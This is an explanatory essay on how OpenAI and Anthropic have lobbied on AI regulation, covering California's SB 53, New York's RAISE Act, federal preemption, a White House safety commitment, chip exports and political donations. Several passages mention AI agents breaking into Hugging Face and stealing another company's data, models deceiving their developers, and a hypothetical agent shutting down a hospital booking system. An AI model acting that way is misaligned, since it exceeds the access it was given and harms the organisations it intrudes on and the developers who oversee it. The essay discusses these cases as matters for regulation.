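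- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including a summary of the risks they found;
- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish those who report a catastrophic danger.

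The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. But the law doesn't require any model to pass a test, so a developer that openly describes a model's dangers and then releases it has not necessarily broken the law.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In an August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which many businesses blame for delaying construction.

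Journalists usually say that OpenAI opposed SB 53, though Lehane's letter never mentions the bill by name. He asked California to count certain federal and European commitments as compliance with state rules. Wanting to avoid duplicate paperwork is reasonable, but the request would have left OpenAI with no new obligations under the law, because it had already made an agreement with CAISI and announced that it would sign the European code. The code is backed by binding European law, but the CAISI agreement was voluntary, so OpenAI could have met an enforceable duty by citing a promise it was free to abandon. Legislators granted a small part of Lehane's request by letting the state accept suitable federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

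OpenAI also subpoenaed an advocate for SB 53, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode. A sheriff delivered the subpoena to his home, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* (April 2026), whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. OpenAI was investigating whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was directing or influencing nonprofits that criticized it. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, so OpenAI had some grounds for asking about him. Calvin said the subpoena also demanded his private messages about SB 53, which had much less to do with Musk's lawsuit.

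### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

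The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. The law did not require OpenAI, which was still testing the models involved, to disclose the incident, but the company did so voluntarily. Quiroz-Gutierrez summarized the law as requiring companies to report any loss of control, but the law requires this only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Neither provision may cover agents that steal data from another company.

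OpenAI proposed a narrow remedy, under which developers would watch for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its "confidential information". That describes the Hugging Face break-in well, but it might not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's booking system without reading any records. On 9 September Lehane proposed a broader rule that would require developers to notify an outside organization promptly, in writing, if a model got past that organization's security without permission and accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. Under that rule, a company could not wait three months to tell a government about a break-in, as happened with the Australian Medicare portal.

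Lehane also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had passed but Newsom had not yet signed. SB 813 would set up a way to approve independent assessors of AI risk, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

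Stanciuc was unimpressed by the national rules he asked for in the same essay. She noted that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, so a large company could comply easily while a smaller one would have to build a department. The criticism is weaker against duties that apply only to the biggest developers, and a law would at least stop OpenAI from dropping those practices when they became expensive. It applies better to the timing, since OpenAI asked for monitoring rules after it had already tightened its own monitoring in response to the break-in.

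### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither company endorsed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said at the time that it was too broad and that smaller companies might be fined for technical breaches.

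Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to SB 53. Both companies welcomed it while asking Congress for a national law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes two differences from California's law. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic had called too short in 2024, and lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers.

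The two companies have nearly the same record on the RAISE Act. Neither risked supporting the stronger version while it could still have become law, and OpenAI's later claim to have supported the act is about as valid as the same claim would be from Anthropic.

Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which requires independent verification of some of what developers disclose. OpenAI says it supported the law. But Platformer reported in April that OpenAI had also backed another Illinois bill, which would have protected developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Two months later, OpenAI published a federal blueprint that opposed blanket protection from liability. Anthropic had proposed nearly the opposite of the second Illinois bill in 2024, under which a careless safety plan would have made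 a developer more likely to be held liable.

Platformer's conclusion that OpenAI had fought legislatures "at every turn" fairly describes how the company treated SB 1047 and, to a lesser degree, SB 53. As a general claim it was too sweeping even in April, because OpenAI had supported bills in Congress and welcomed the RAISE Act.

### Whether federal law should override the states

OpenAI's preference for federal rules had different implications in 2025, when the federal government was not offering any. In March of that year, the company suggested to the White House that AI developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws. House Republicans went further and passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. Amodei had argued against the ban in The New York Times in June, calling it too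 blunt. He worried that it would stop states from acting, with no national policy to replace their laws.

The Trump administration kept trying to block state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In spring 2026 his officials pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety and transparency bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Then the security flaws that Mythos could find alarmed the same officials. By early May they were discussing government reviews of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when Biden was president. In Platformer's view, a ban on state laws had become even less likely.

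OpenAI published its federal blueprint a month later. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress turns what they have in common into a national law, which then overrides the state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states against "mission creep", arguing that they lack the access to classified information and the technical staff to handle national security risks. By September he was urging states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted, and he wrote that aligning their laws did not mean freezing them.

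OpenAI made a large concession when it stopped asking for relief from state rules with no federal rules in their place. This brought it close to Anthropic on what states should do now. The two companies still disagree about what states may do once Congress acts, because Anthropic wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed.

OpenAI's conduct in August is a good argument for Anthropic's side. Within about a month of the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had found a gap in SB 53 and asked California to close it. If Congress had already overridden that law, OpenAI could only have asked Congress, where an amendment can take years. OpenAI can reply that 50 legislatures filling the same gap in different ways would cause confusion, and that a federal agency with power to update the rules could act as fast as California, though Congress would have to give an agency that power.

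Congress has not adopted either approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that one federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely followed the three states' frontier rules, but that overriding the states remained sensitive. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that in September Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were privately negotiating another framework, and that OpenAI was lobbying for one publicly and behind the scenes.

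### The White House agreement

With no federal law expected soon, the companies made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Amodei signed for Anthropic and Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other four as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

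The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" on their models and to have internal and external auditors check whether those controls work. Each company's board would set up a committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort.

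He called the agreement "morally binding", which means it has no legal force of its own. Under SB 53, a company that ignores its published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A company that ignores the White House agreement risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Some signatories were already doing part of what they agreed to, as Rugaber and colleagues noted, so they promised little more than to continue.

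Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the agreement balanced regulation with room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's break-ins. According to the agreement, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". But Trump had said earlier the same day that he would never stifle the technology, so any such law would probably have to come from Congress.

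The signatures show very little about how OpenAI and Anthropic differ, because both companies were already asking Congress for more than the agreement contains. Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Altman said in a television interview that day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

### Selling chips abroad

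The companies disagree more about exports of advanced chips, where Anthropic wants tighter controls. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of these chips, and American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which of them China can buy.

Amodei gave his reasons in a January 2025 essay. He argued that Chinese engineers are as able as American ones, so access to millions of chips would largely decide whether China could match the United States. If China could not, he wrote, democracies might gain a long lead and could use some of it to work on safety. After Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, Amodei said in Davos in January 2026 that this was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

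Altman also wants democracies to lead in AI. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, traces this argument to Altman's 2024 Washington Post op-ed. Altman argues that either the United States and its allies build the technology and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He puts more weight on supplying AI to friendly countries than on keeping it from hostile ones. In August 2025 he told reporters his instinct was that chip export controls don't work, because China could build its own factories or find other workarounds.

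OpenAI has not asked for unrestricted sales to China, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much export controls achieve. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Amodei can argue that the gap would have closed without the controls, while Altman can argue that four years of controls should have widened it.

Each company would also profit from the policies it recommends. Tighter controls would hold back the cheap Chinese models that compete with Claude, though they would help OpenAI in the same way. OpenAI has partnered with foreign governments and investors on data centers, including a very large one in the United Arab Emirates, and those projects need American export licenses. The stronger objection to Anthropic's position is that its own plan for a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation.

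### Political money

The largest gifts connected with OpenAI came from its president, Brockman, not the company. 김 (2026), in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*, noted that he had given a large sum to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a single federal policy on AI in place of differing state laws. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was the other main backer when Leading the Future launched in August 2025.

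| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | About $25 million in 2025 | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump | $25 million in 2025 | Personal |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | The company's |

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress, so the group was in effect warning other state legislators that they might face similar opposition if they sponsored similar bills. OpenAI itself did not take part. When Anthropic announced its gift in February, Lehane told OpenAI's staff that the company did not fund super PACs but that employees were free to spend their own money.

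Anthropic gave to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Two former members of Congress lead the group, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Platformer reported in April that Anthropic has said its donations can't be used to influence federal elections. But a group that receives $20 million for issue advertising can spend more of its other money on candidates. Anthropic also hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong ties to Trump, after its fight with the Pentagon.

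Anthropic spent corporate money on the campaign over AI rules, and OpenAI said it would not. Few politicians would conclude from this that Anthropic is the more politically active company, because Brockman gave $25 million of his own money. He co-founded OpenAI, helps to run it and signed the White House agreement on its behalf, so a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill would be unlikely to ignore his gifts. Still, the gifts are evidence of his own views and do not show that OpenAI's endorsements of state bills in September 2026 were insincere. The gift to MAGA Inc. may have had little to do with AI rules.

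### Before and after the summer of 2026

Until about June 2026, the companies had clearly different records. Anthropic gave qualified support to SB 1047 and full support to SB 53 before the governor had decided on either bill, and it opposed a federal ban on state laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, sought a way to avoid SB 53's requirements and asked for relief from state rules in general. The RAISE Act is the exception, because both companies praised it only once doing so carried little risk.

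Since then, OpenAI has changed its position more than Anthropic has. It has asked for a stronger SB 53, endorsed four state bills before the governor signed them, and backed outside verification in the House's FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has moved further from OpenAI's position by calling for a power to block releases. The two companies now agree on most of what a developer should have to disclose and on the need for outside checks. They still disagree about whether states may go beyond a federal law and how much chip controls can achieve.

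The break-in at Hugging Face is the simplest explanation for OpenAI's change, but it is incomplete because OpenAI published its blueprint in June, before the break-in. By then, Mythos had already changed minds in Washington and some kind of federal law looked more likely. A company that expects a law has good reason to help write it. Supporting similar laws in several states also makes it easier to ask Congress for one national version that overrides them all. The better test of OpenAI's conviction will be whether it supports a bill that goes against its own interests, for example by delaying a release.

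OpenAI's lobbying has changed more than the way it describes Anthropic. In April 2026, Platformer reported, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's message relied on fear, restriction and the belief that "a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, responded that the company's leaders should "stop caricaturing Anthropic". Altman made the same charge as Dresser, without naming Anthropic, when he spoke to Politico about a single laboratory in San Francisco. By then, the two companies were asking legislators for more of the same things than ever before.
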